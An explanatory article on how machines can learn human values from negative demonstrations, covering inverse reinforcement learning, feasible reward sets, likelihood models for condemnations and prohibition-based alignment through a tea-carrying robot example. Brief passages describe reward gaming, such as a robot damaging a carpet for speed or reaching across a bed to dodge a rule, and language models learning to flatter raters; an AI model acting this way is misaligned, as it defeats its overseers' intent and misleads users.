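# Learning Values from Negative Human Examples: Interpreting and Weighting Demonstrations of What Not to Do

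## What is a negative demonstration, and how does a machine learn values from behaviour?

A negative demonstration is a recorded course of action that a person presents or labels as one a machine should not take, while a positive demonstration is one presented as an example to follow. Both belong to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a behaviour from recordings of someone carrying it out. The usual reason for using imitation learning is that people can often show how to do a task that they could not program (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). One early success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from images.

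The same approach extends from skills to values. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different aims. Drivers make these trade-offs even when they can't state them, and a machine can try to infer them from how people drive.

Most of this research relies on good examples. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the learner's task as imitating "proficient agents". *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) observes that current robot-learning systems all "assume the demonstrations are worth imitating". Recordings of failure are mostly discarded, in the belief that a learner can gain from them only by leaving them out. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes this belief as a foundational assumption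 of the field.

### Situations, actions and rewards

Suppose a household robot carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to the living room. It moves quickly, passes close to a sleeping child, and spills some of the tea.

At every moment the robot is in some situation, or "state" in the technical literature, which includes its position, how full the cup is, and where the child lies. In each situation it takes an action, such as speeding up or turning left. The whole sequence of situations and actions, from kitchen to living room, is a trajectory. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. At the living-room door, a policy might send the robot the short way past the child nine times in ten and the long way one time in ten.

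A reward function scores each action in each situation, and here it serves as the learner's working model of what people value. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the scores along it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and the machine searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that rewards are hard to design and that a policy can score well on a badly designed one by behaving in ways nobody wanted. For example, a robot rewarded only for fast delivery may damage the carpet to save time.

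Imitation learning offers two ways around this. Behaviour cloning skips the reward and fits the policy directly, by learning to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two on a robot that has to cross a city. With cloning, the robot might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. With IRL, it might learn a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which carries over to new streets. In the tea example, a reward for keeping clear of sleeping children would likewise apply in any house, including those where a copied route would be no use.

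### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". "Optimal" means that the person being observed did the best thing available according to the reward function that the learner is trying to find.

Methods in this tradition often assume a simple form for the reward as well. Abbeel and Ng treat it as a sum of known features, meaning measurable quantities, each multiplied by an unknown weight. For the tea trip:

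reward = w₁ × (speed) + w₂ × (closeness to the child) + w₃ × (tea spilled)

The weights represent the values. For example, a household that wants its tea soon, its child undisturbed and its floor dry has a positive w₁ and negative w₂ and w₃.

A policy's feature expectation is the average amount of a feature it accumulates, for example the average number of millilitres spilled per trip. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's average reward depends only on its feature expectations and the weights. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the learner's feature expectations are within a small distance of the expert's, its average reward is almost the same as the expert's. This holds for any true weights whose overall size is within a fixed limit, so the learner doesn't need to find out what the expert was trying to achieve.

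Two difficulties remain. Many sets of weights explain the same behaviour: if every weight is zero, then everything anyone does is optimal. And people make mistakes, so often no single interesting set of weights makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by replacing the perfect chooser with a noisy one. In their model people can take any trajectory, but better trajectories are exponentially more likely. Among all the probability distributions that match the recorded feature averages, it is the one that adds no further preferences of its own. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the idea in a general form that covers other kinds of human choice too:

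P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 1, a trip worth two points more than its rival is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. When β is 0.1, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, and when β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the noisy chooser's behaviour approaches that of the perfect one.

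To fit the weights, the learner takes each feature's average in the recordings, subtracts the average that its current weights predict, and moves the weight in the direction of the difference. It repeats this until the two averages agree. Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features describing the roads and turns. The model described the drivers' behaviour well. On 7,403 trips it had not seen, its most likely route shared on average 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that assumed the fastest route.

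### Why the learner copies a bad example that carries no label

Now suppose the robot's training data consist of ten tea trips, none marked as bad. Seven pass close to the child, because the shortest route runs there, and on six the tea spills. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of all possible trips pass near the child, that half spill the tea, and that each feature varies independently of the others.

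With all its weights at zero, the learner predicts that half the trips will pass close to the child, but seven in ten of the recorded trips do. This difference of 0.2 raises the weight on closeness until the model also predicts seven in ten, which happens at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The weight on spilling settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Both weights are positive, so the fitted reward function treats passing close to the child and spilling the tea as things people want. A robot that plans the trip with the highest learned reward will do both every time, which is worse than the people it learned from.

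Bad trips do less damage when they are rarer. If only two in ten trips pass close to the child, the weight on closeness is about −1.39, and a robot that plans for the highest reward keeps its distance. A robot that follows the fitted probabilities still passes close on one trip in five, because it has to match the feature expectation. The guarantee about matching the expert doesn't prevent this, since it only ensures that the learner does as well as whoever made the recordings.

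*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes how fitting by likelihood tends to give higher reward to whatever people do often, even where it is not the best thing to do. The noise in the model accounts for some kinds of error, such as drifting a little left of the ideal path on one trip and a little right on the next, because they average out. Spilling does not average out, because no opposite error on another trip can offset it.

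Some methods try to identify the bad recordings without labels. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), methods by Zheng and by Choi and their colleagues can tolerate a small number of bad demonstrations, but they need a majority of expert ones to identify the outliers. In a household where nearly everyone cuts past the child's bed, the outlier would be the careful trip.

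A deeper obstacle is that β and the reward appear in the noisy-choice formula only as a product. Reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who seeks out what they value looks exactly like a person with the opposite values who systematically picks the worst option. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, part of a series of posts on inferring human values from behaviour, makes the general point that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot separate a fully rational agent from a fully anti-rational one. This usually seems to matter little in practice, since people mostly try to get what they want. But it matters when someone spills tea on purpose to show a robot what not to do, because the person is then choosing badly by their own values and only a label can reveal it.

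### Five kinds of negative example

Negative examples come about in different ways, which affects what a learner may conclude from them. The most important factors are what the person was trying to do and who supplied the label, meaning the judgement that the behaviour was bad.

In a failed attempt, the person aims for the right outcome but doesn't achieve it. For example, a family member steering the robot by remote control to deliver a full cup might catch a wheel on the rug. That person, or whoever reviews the recording later, labels the attempt a failure. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* describes a method by Grollman and Billard (2011) for cases where a human tries a task and cannot do it. The method requires someone to mark the recordings as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for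 Human-Centric Environments* notes that failed trajectories often contain long correct stretches and one local error that ruins the result.

People also stage violations in order to teach. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) present one of the first algorithms to learn from failed as well as successful demonstrations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, and note that for some tasks it may be easier to produce a failure on purpose than a success. A parent might tell the robot that it must never carry tea past the bed, then steer it along that route with a cup of cold water. The person who performs the act also labels it, and the violation is what they mean to show. Shiarlis and colleagues use the term "failed demonstrations" both for these staged failures and for those of someone learning by trial and error, who is trying to succeed.

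When wrongdoing is observed in the wild, nobody is teaching. A lodger rushes past the child with a dripping cup, not caring who wakes up. The lodger is pursuing private ends, perhaps with great skill, so a third party such as a bystander or a paid annotator has to label the behaviour, and often nobody does. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30 per cent of their taxi trips for being too short, too circular or too noisy, but none of those criteria concerned how considerately anyone drove. If the data include real wrongdoers, IRL could work exactly as designed and recover the wrongdoers' values.

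When a person corrects or punishes the learner, the bad behaviour is the learner's own, and the intervention marks it as bad. Jeon and colleagues show how to read several such interventions as noisy choices. Someone who pushes the robot away from the bed has chosen that push over all the other available pushes. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen the trip so far, followed by standing still, over letting the robot finish the trip. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how it performs relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues read a punishment as evidence that the trajectory the person expected was better than the one the robot produced. So a family may scold a usually careful robot for spilling a spoonful but not scold a clumsy one for the same spill.

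The last kind comes from language models, programs that generate text. Someone asks a model how to get hot tea across a room where a child is asleep, and the model writes two answers, one of which recommends the shortest route, past the bed. A human rater prefers the other. The model produced the behaviour and the rater supplied the label, but the rater only meant to choose the better of two texts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats ratings and comparisons as separate types of feedback. A rating places one piece of behaviour on a scale, while a comparison only puts two in order, so a rejected answer may be dangerous or just slightly duller than the other. The label is much stronger if the rater marks the answer itself as harmful. Developers use rejected answers as training data, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) connects this work to IRL by including failures in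 a method for reconstructing the rewards used to train a language model.

### Bad is different from less than optimal

A large body of research deals with imperfect demonstrators and is easy to mistake for research on negative demonstrations. Kim and colleagues define a policy's suboptimality as the highest overall reward that any policy could earn, minus the overall reward that this one earns. To calculate a policy's overall reward, they multiply the reward for each pair of situation and action by how often the policy reaches that pair (its visitation distribution), then add up the results.

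A robot that makes a wide detour around the child and arrives with lukewarm tea is suboptimal by this measure, but the trip is acceptable and a learner could reasonably imitate it. To learn from such recordings, Kim and colleagues set an upper limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. They therefore treat each recording as evidence that the behaviour was at least as good as the limit requires. A negative label is evidence that the behaviour was bad, so they list work on failed or negatively labelled behaviour as a separate line of research.

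Whether a trajectory is a negative demonstration depends on what a person has done with it, not on how far it falls short under the reward function. A beginner's very slow delivery and a parent's staged spill may fall equally far below the best possible trip, but the beginner offers the recording as something to follow, while the parent offers it as something to avoid. A rejected answer may fall only slightly below the best one. A learner therefore can't conclude from a low score that a recording was condemned, or work out how low to score a recording just from knowing that it was condemned.

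## What can bad examples teach that good examples cannot?

Good demonstrations leave a learner unsure about harm, because people who act well seldom go near it. Suppose the route past the sleeping child is four steps shorter than the route round the far side of the room, each step costs one point, and a parent carrying tea always goes the long way. The learner can infer that passing the bed costs at least four points, since otherwise the short route would have been the better choice. It can't infer any more than that. A cost of five points, because the child might stir, explains the detour, and so does a cost of five thousand, because hot tea might scald the child. (Cost here means expected harm, which combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is.)

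Observing more trips helps only up to a point. In the noisy-choice model with β at 1, a parent who assigns a five-point penalty to passing would take the short route 27 per cent of the time, so a couple of dozen detours in a row make a penalty that small implausible. With a 20-point penalty, the parent would take the short route about once in nine million trips, and no household will record enough trips to distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 5,000.

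This is reward ambiguity, meaning that many reward functions explain the same good behaviour. It is harmless while the robot works in the same room, since they all lead to the same route. But if the family moves a sofa and the detour grows to ten steps, a robot that has settled on a penalty of five will cut past the bed.

Language learning theory offers a close parallel. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a classic result by Gold about a learner that sees only correct sentences from an unknown language. If the learner guesses a language that contains all the correct sentences and some incorrect ones, no correct sentence will contradict the guess, but incorrect sentences labelled as such will. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result about detecting false output from language models. Detection from correct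 examples alone is as hard as identifying the whole language, but it is always possible with labelled negative examples, provided the labelled examples eventually cover everything.

A robot whose reward function is too permissive is in much the same position, since every careful trip is consistent with that function. The parallel is imperfect because a sentence doesn't show what the speaker gave up to produce it. A parent who walks four extra steps is making an extra effort for some reason, and the robot can learn from that.

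### Keeping every reward function that fits

The reward functions that Kim and colleagues keep, because every demonstrator stays within the limit under them, form the feasible reward set. A reward function r is here a list of numbers, one for each pair of situation and action, none of them negative and all adding up to one. The overall reward of a demonstrator with visitation distribution d is written r·d. If demonstrator k has the declared limit εₖ, then r stays in the set only if

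r·d′ − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for the visitation distribution d′ of every possible policy.

Each rival policy adds one linear inequality that rules out some reward functions. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities from all the demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when that person's behaviour, measured by some surviving reward function, is worse than the declared limit allows. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose earlier demonstrators used N situation-action pairs between them, and the newcomer spends a share α of the time on other pairs. The set shrinks whenever the newcomer's limit is below α/N. The proof uses a reward function that spreads its points equally over the N familiar pairs and gives none to any others. Every earlier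 demonstrator scores perfectly under this function, but the newcomer falls short by α/N, so a limit below that rules the function out. With 50 familiar pairs and a fifth of the newcomer's time spent on new ones, the test requires a limit below 0.004.

Sufficiently varied demonstrators can identify the right reward functions even if none of them acts nearly optimally. A reward function is wrong if the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal under it by more than some small amount δ. A demonstrator rules out a wrong function if, under some correct function, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the declared limit, and the best behaviour's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the wrong function than under that correct one. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong function then exceeds the limit. If such a demonstrator exists for every wrong function, the best behaviour is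 at most δ short of optimal under every function that remains.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the best behaviour under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

They also prove that standard estimators can stay wrong by a constant amount even when the feasible set is almost exactly right. In one construction, a single demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and has a tight limit, while many others always take the wrong action and have limits so loose that they rule nothing out. These others don't change the feasible set, but if there are enough of them, a likelihood-based method scores the wrong action higher. In another construction, methods that learn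 from rankings fail. Two demonstrators who mostly take a middling action and one who takes the best action each rank above a demonstrator who takes the worst action. All three comparisons are correct, but none compares the best action with the middling one, and the best-fitting reward function assigns all its reward to the middling action.

The guarantees depend on accurate limits. If someone overstates how good a demonstrator is, the method may discard the correct reward function, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true limits may be unknown in practice.

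### What a condemnation adds

A reward function that gives every action in every situation the same score can never be ruled out, however many demonstrators take part, because nobody can exceed a limit under it. To avoid selecting it, Kim and colleagues choose the remaining function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy they assume is much worse. So even a method built on acceptable behaviour needs an example of bad behaviour. Kim and colleagues also credit Shiarlis and colleagues with showing that failed demonstrations can reduce reward ambiguity.

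Imperfect but acceptable demonstrations put an upper limit on how bad something can be. In the simplest example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), an optimal expert takes one action, and a weaker expert, whose shortfall is at most ξ, takes another. The difference in reward between the two actions must then lie between 0 and ξ. A second expert who behaves just like the first adds no information. In the tea example, suppose a grandparent cuts past the bed, and the learner knows that the grandparent's trips are at most six points worse than the parent's. The penalty for passing the bed is then at most ten points, and the parent's detours show that it is at least four.

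A condemnation instead raises the lower bound on the penalty for passing. If the parent condemns the short route as at least 100 points worse than the detour, the penalty is at least 104 points.

Ceilings are mathematically convenient because the reward functions that satisfy one form a convex set, so the average of any two also satisfies it. Floors generally lack this property. A parent who condemns a trip as at least one point below the best available is claiming that some alternative beats it by at least a point, without specifying which. Suppose the robot can go past the bed, round it, or through the garden, and the parent condemns going past. One reward function scores the three routes 0, 1 and −1. Another scores them 0, −1 and 1. Both fit the parent's judgment, but their average scores every route at 0, which makes going past the bed as good as any other route. The learner therefore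 has to consider each possible better alternative separately.

The problem disappears when the parent names the better alternative. "Going round beats going past by at least one point" becomes

r·(d_round − d_past) ≥ 1,

which is a single linear inequality. Kim and colleagues show how to add such comparisons to the feasible set, and that margins add up along a chain. If A beats B by two points and B beats C by three, every surviving reward function must put at least five points between its best and worst policies.

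*Learning from Failures* applies the same geometry to language models. Each pair of a preferred and a rejected answer confines the reward weights to one side of a plane, and requiring a margin on some pairs strictly shrinks the region that remains. The method requires this margin on "failures", which are pairs that the reward model gets wrong or scores almost equally. However, the algorithm's designers set the size of the margin, which the raters never stated. If two answers score almost equally because they are almost equally good, forcing a margin makes the region smaller but less accurate.

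A condemnation without a margin may add nothing. If the parent stages the short route, condemns it and names the detour as better, the learner finds out that the penalty for passing the bed is more than four points, which the parent's own trips had already shown. Comparing the short route with something worse than the detour teaches more. Suppose going without tea loses 200 points, and the parent would still prefer that to letting the robot carry tea past the bed. Then the penalty for passing is more than 200 points. Ordinary good behaviour would rarely reveal this, because the parent can always take the detour and never has to choose between the short route and no tea.

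### Can careful experts reveal danger on their own?

People can reveal a hazard by avoiding it, so some researchers learn about danger without bad examples. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) starts from a safe demonstration and searches for trajectories that score better on the task's objective and break no known rule. Since the demonstrator did not take them, they must break an unknown rule.

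Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a model of a robot's movements from recordings of an expert. Their program makes small random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results with this model, and treats any version that earns more reward than the expert's as a violation. They prove that a path with a higher reward must be forbidden if the expert is perfectly optimal and the simulation is exact. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that the program inferred had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A competing method scored 0.425, although it also received recordings that might contain violations. Any violations in those recordings were not labelled, so the result is weak evidence about negative demonstrations, but it shows how much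 a learner can get from good behaviour alone.

This approach depends on knowing what the expert was otherwise trying to achieve. The main version of Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that the rest of the reward function is known, because the learner needs to know which paths earn more reward to identify the ones the expert gave up. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints may explain the same safe trajectories, so methods of this kind look for the smallest set. A constraint also turns a penalty of at least four points into an absolute ban, so if the parent made the same detour to avoid a squeaky floorboard, the learner would ban the floorboard as firmly as it bans the bed.

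Even with perfect data, safe demonstrations do not reveal exactly where the harm lies. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of someone driving safely through a forest, who never hits a tree and never gets into a position where hitting one is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against crashing from a rule against every position that makes a crash inevitable. The learned constraint covers all those positions, so it depends on how the original car steers and brakes, and it would be too small for a lorry that needs more room to stop. A recorded crash, labelled at the moment of impact, would show where the tree is.

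Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) give the best reply to the problem of five or five thousand in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*. They observe that people take more care when a catastrophe is possible, even though care takes effort. An infant animal can learn to fear a predator from its parent's reaction without seeing an attack. To use this signal, Hanslope and Aitchison built a small grid in which moves sometimes go astray, with a cliff along one edge. The player chooses a level of care c for each move and incurs a penalty proportional to c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, so each additional level halves the chance of a slip.

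The chosen level shows how bad the player thinks a fall would be. To simplify, suppose each level of care takes one point off the score and every slip at the edge ends in a fall. Moving from level 9 to level 10 reduces the chance of falling by 1 in 1,024, so a player who gives up a point for this must think a fall is at least as bad as losing 1,024 points. Moving to level 11 would reduce the chance by a further 1 in 2,048, so a player who stops at 10 must think a fall is no worse than losing 2,048 points. A graded choice therefore puts both a lower and an upper limit on this judgment, while a yes-or-no choice of route gives only a lower limit.

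The program recovered the severity of falling from ten rounds played by one of the researchers, although the inferred rewards varied considerably. A maximum-entropy method without levels of care, given 10,000 computer-generated rounds, found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty. The comparison is rough, because that method ran in a version of the grid where moves always went as intended. In a separate test with a computer-generated expert, the program favoured reward functions with the widest possible gaps between actions, up to a cap of 1,000, which may account for some of the severity it found.

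Careful experts therefore weaken the claim that only bad examples can teach severity. But they teach it only where people go near a hazard, understand it, and can adjust how careful they are. People carrying tea don't take detours to avoid pouring it into the fish tank, because pouring it there would save no steps. If a new task gives the robot a reason to empty cups quickly, the recorded detours provide no evidence against emptying them into the tank, whereas a single labelled example of that mistake would.

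### Are rejections better data than preferences?

Cheng (2026) goes much further in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, arguing that what people reject is structurally better training data for language models than what they prefer. When a rater picks the better of two answers, the choice reflects accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. Cheng argues that no finite number of comparisons can capture this. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with the user, so models trained on their preferences learn to flatter.

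According to Cheng, each prohibition either applies or doesn't, can be checked without reference to the others, and stays the same across contexts. Each new prohibition rules out some possible answers and never restores any, until almost any remaining answer is acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirming cases could prove. The paper reports no new experiments and draws its empirical support from other groups' work on training with rejected answers alone.

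Prohibitions and preferences both steadily narrow the options. Cheng counts the answers that remain allowed. If we instead count the reward functions that remain possible, each consistent comparison narrows those too, and so can each imperfect demonstrator in Kim and colleagues' method.

Popper's asymmetry is less useful to a learner than it first appears. A staged spill refutes the claim that every way of carrying tea is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the fault lay in the route, the speed or the fullness of the cup. Cheng's examples, such as "do not fabricate citations", are already stated as general rules, whereas a negative demonstration is a single case from which the learner has to work out the rule. There may be no end to the possible mistakes, so however many cases are listed, the behaviors left off the list may still be unsafe. Asking raters what to reject doesn't necessarily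 remove flattery either, because a rater who likes agreement can mark disagreement as wrong.

The claim about context is partly right. A false statement about a country's capital is false no matter who asks. But Cheng's list of prohibitions also includes revealing private information, and a hospital may have good reason to give a patient's records to a new doctor but not to a neighbour.

Courts have long dealt with this problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose basing safety constraints for AI on negative human rights, which protect people from interference. These include the rights to life, to property and to freedom from torture. They explain that most of these rights are qualified, so a court asks which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified.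 When free speech conflicts with privacy, nobody can say in advance which will prevail. The right not to be tortured is a rare exception that always takes precedence. A verdict can thus be as clear-cut as Cheng wants, lawful or unlawful, even though the reasoning behind it depends heavily on context. A learner that sees only the verdict "unlawful" will miss that reasoning and may avoid conduct that a court would allow.

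### Is avoiding wrongs enough?

Values rank the available outcomes, so they can single out a best policy, whereas norms rule out some conduct, and many different policies can comply with them equally well. For example, a robot that stays in the kitchen complies with a rule against waking sleeping children. Some norms also require action, such as helping an injured person in the street, which a list of forbidden acts will not produce.

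The purpose therefore has to come from something else. Cheng relies on the language model's earlier training to make sensible answers likely once further training has suppressed the bad ones, and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive examples. Bajgar and Horenovsky likewise offer rights as a partial specification, to which developers would have to add positive goals.

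Adding a goal brings back a danger that prohibitions seemed to remove. A robot whose only goal is to deliver tea quickly, and which is forbidden to drive past the bed, may reach across the bed with its arm instead. Capable systems that pursue a goal tend to choose the nearest strategy that nobody has thought to forbid. Fixed prohibitions are especially vulnerable to this, and ones that people keep revising as circumstances change may work better.

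The case for giving prohibitions priority is stronger when the aim is to prevent catastrophe than when it is to specify ideal behaviour. People who disagree about what a good life involves can often agree that nobody should be killed or robbed. Bajgar and Horenovsky choose negative rights partly because they expect countries to agree on them more easily than on rights to be given something, such as health care. They see providing such things as mainly the state's duty. If AI systems avoid the worst outcomes, people can keep working on the questions they still disagree about.

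Bajgar and Horenovsky make rights learnable for a machine by defining conduct as compliant if a particular court or similar body would judge it so. The AI system would predict that judgment for each plan and discard plans likely to violate a right. It could be trained on thousands of past cases, including conduct that courts condemned and similar conduct that they allowed. These cases would show the boundary between the two far better than a collection of obvious crimes would.

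Almost every action carries some tiny risk of violating a right, so a machine that refused to take any such risk could do almost nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore suggest a very high but finite penalty for violations, which the system would weight by the probability of a violation when it plans. Someone then has to decide how high the penalty should be, since that can't be determined from a verdict of "unlawful" alone.

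## What does a person mean when showing or condemning a bad action?

When a parent calls one of the robot's tea trips bad, the robot doesn't learn which part of the trip was wrong, how bad a trip must be before the parent objects, or what the parent would have preferred. To learn anything about values, it needs an assumption about what leads people to show or condemn an action.

Statisticians call this assumption a likelihood model. For each reward function that the learner is considering, the model gives the probability that the person would have behaved as they did. Bayes' rule then updates the learner's beliefs:

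new belief in a reward function ∝ old belief × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to one. Two robots that record the same spill and the same complaint can learn opposite values if their likelihood models differ.

### Four readings of a bad trip

One reading turns the noisy-choice formula upside down. The learner assumes that the person was aiming for bad results, so worse trips are exponentially more likely:

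P(trip) = exp(−β × reward of the trip) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × reward) over all possible trips

This reversed-reward model fits some staged violations, because someone who sets out to be rude looks like someone who values rudeness. Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 59 negative demonstrations for a robot that has to move politely among people, deliberately steering it in a simulator to run into people, follow them or stand next to them. When they fitted an ordinary IRL method to these recordings, the resulting reward function also generated inappropriate behaviour.

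The reversed-reward model fails for honest mistakes, because most of what happens in a failed attempt is right. Suppose a family member steers the robot through ten deliveries and spills some tea on every one, but keeps well clear of the sleeping child on nine. If half of all possible trips keep clear, the model can match the nine-in-ten rate only by giving "keeps clear of the child" a weight of −ln(0.9/0.1), or about −2.2. The robot then infers that the family wants it near the child. More careful steering makes the error worse, since keeping clear on 99 trips in 100 gives a weight of about −4.6. Some algorithms try to locate the harmful step instead of reversing the whole trip.

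A threshold model avoids this by explaining only the label. The person condemns a trip when its total reward falls below some level of acceptability:

P(condemn) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (threshold − reward of the trip)))

In this model, a person complains half the time about a trip whose value is exactly at their threshold, and nearly always about one far below it. The model assumes nothing about what the person making the trip intended, so it suits failed attempts, wrongdoing that a bystander reports, and answers that a rater marks as harmful. One large loss can put an otherwise fine trip below the threshold, so a complaint gives the robot no reason to treat the good parts as bad. The difficulty is that people have different thresholds and seldom state them.

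Under a comparison model, the person condemns a trip because they had something better in mind:

P(condemn) = exp(β × reward of the alternative) ÷ (exp(β × reward of the alternative) + exp(β × reward of the trip))

Comparing the bad action with an alternative fits punishment, which Jeon and colleagues measure against the trajectory the person expected. It also fits the rejected answer in a pair, where the alternative is recorded. The formula is the threshold formula with the alternative's reward in place of the threshold. This difference matters because the alternative, unlike a fixed threshold, changes with the situation.

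Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to words. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Likewise, a parent who forbids the route past the bed presumably still wants the tea. How a person objects can also be informative. Someone who switches the robot off could have nudged it onto a better course instead, which suggests that switching it off was the more fitting response.

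The last reading is a teaching model, in which the person picks an example because it will be informative. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write it as

P(example) ∝ (the belief in the right answer that the example would give a learner)^α

The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among all true examples.

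This model fits staged violations in which the parent thinks about what the robot will conclude. Suppose the parent objects to any pass within a certain distance of the child, and the robot considers limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres equally likely. The parent stages a pass at 3 metres and condemns it. If the robot uses only the label, it gives limits of 3, 4 and 5 metres a probability of 33 per cent each. If it assumes a teacher with α at 1, the probabilities become 51, 31 and 18 per cent, because a parent with a 5-metre limit could have taught it more by staging a pass at 5 metres. Shafto and colleagues let teacher and learner keep adjusting to each other's reasoning until nothing changes. In this example, that would put all the robot's belief on 3 metres.

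### Finding the fault in a trip

Under the threshold model, a learner can work out which part of a trip was wrong. Suppose the robot knows that the parent objects to exactly one of three things (spilling, passing close to the child, or going fast) and considers each equally likely. A trip without the fault scores 0, a trip with it scores −6, the threshold is −3 and β is 1. The parent then condemns 95 per cent of the trips that contain the fault and 5 per cent of those that don't.

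The first trip is fast, passes close to the child and spills the tea, and the parent condemns it. All three hypotheses predict this equally well, so they stay tied. Next, the robot makes a fast trip but keeps its distance from the child and spills nothing, and the parent is happy with it. That would be surprising if speed were the fault. Finally, the robot repeats the first trip without spilling anything, and the parent accepts this too.

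| Trip and verdict | Spilling | Closeness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fast, close, spilled: condemned | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fast, distant, dry: accepted | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| Fast, close, dry: accepted | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Only the successful trips help the robot tell the three hypotheses apart here, but it still needs the condemned trip. If the robot had also considered a fourth hypothesis, that the parent minded none of the three things, and had given each a probability of 25 per cent, the condemnation would have cut the fourth to under 2 per cent. Without the condemnation, the parent's approval of two trips without spills would have given the robot no reason to think that spilling mattered.

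The first and last trips are a minimal pair: they differ in one respect and received opposite verdicts. If the parent had condemned the last trip too, the robot's probability that the parent objected to closeness would have risen to 91 per cent, but only because the robot had ruled out combinations of reasons in advance. A parent who minds speed only near the child would have given the same verdicts, and the robot would need to see a slow, close trip to distinguish that parent from one who minds closeness at any speed.

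Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, built a learning program around such pairs in his 1970 doctoral thesis. The program learned concepts like "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. A teacher first showed it an arch, then a series of near misses, arrangements that failed to be arches in one important respect. From an example in which the two uprights touched, the program inferred that the uprights of an arch must not touch. From one in which the top block lay on the ground, it inferred that the uprights must support the top block. If an example differed from an arch in several respects, the program had to guess which difference mattered, so its success depended heavily on how well the teacher chose the examples.

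A near miss shows where acceptable behaviour ends, but it gives little idea of how bad the more serious violations are. Knowing that the parent barely minds a pass at 3 metres doesn't help the robot judge how harmful it would be to tip hot tea over the child.

### How people choose their examples

People choose near misses when they know they are teaching. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, who saw the rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess where it was. Adjusted for area, 97 per cent of the outside points fell in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, and none fell in the farthest. Students who believed a teacher had chosen their examples drew rectangles with edges close to the outside points, while students who had picked the points themselves did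 not.

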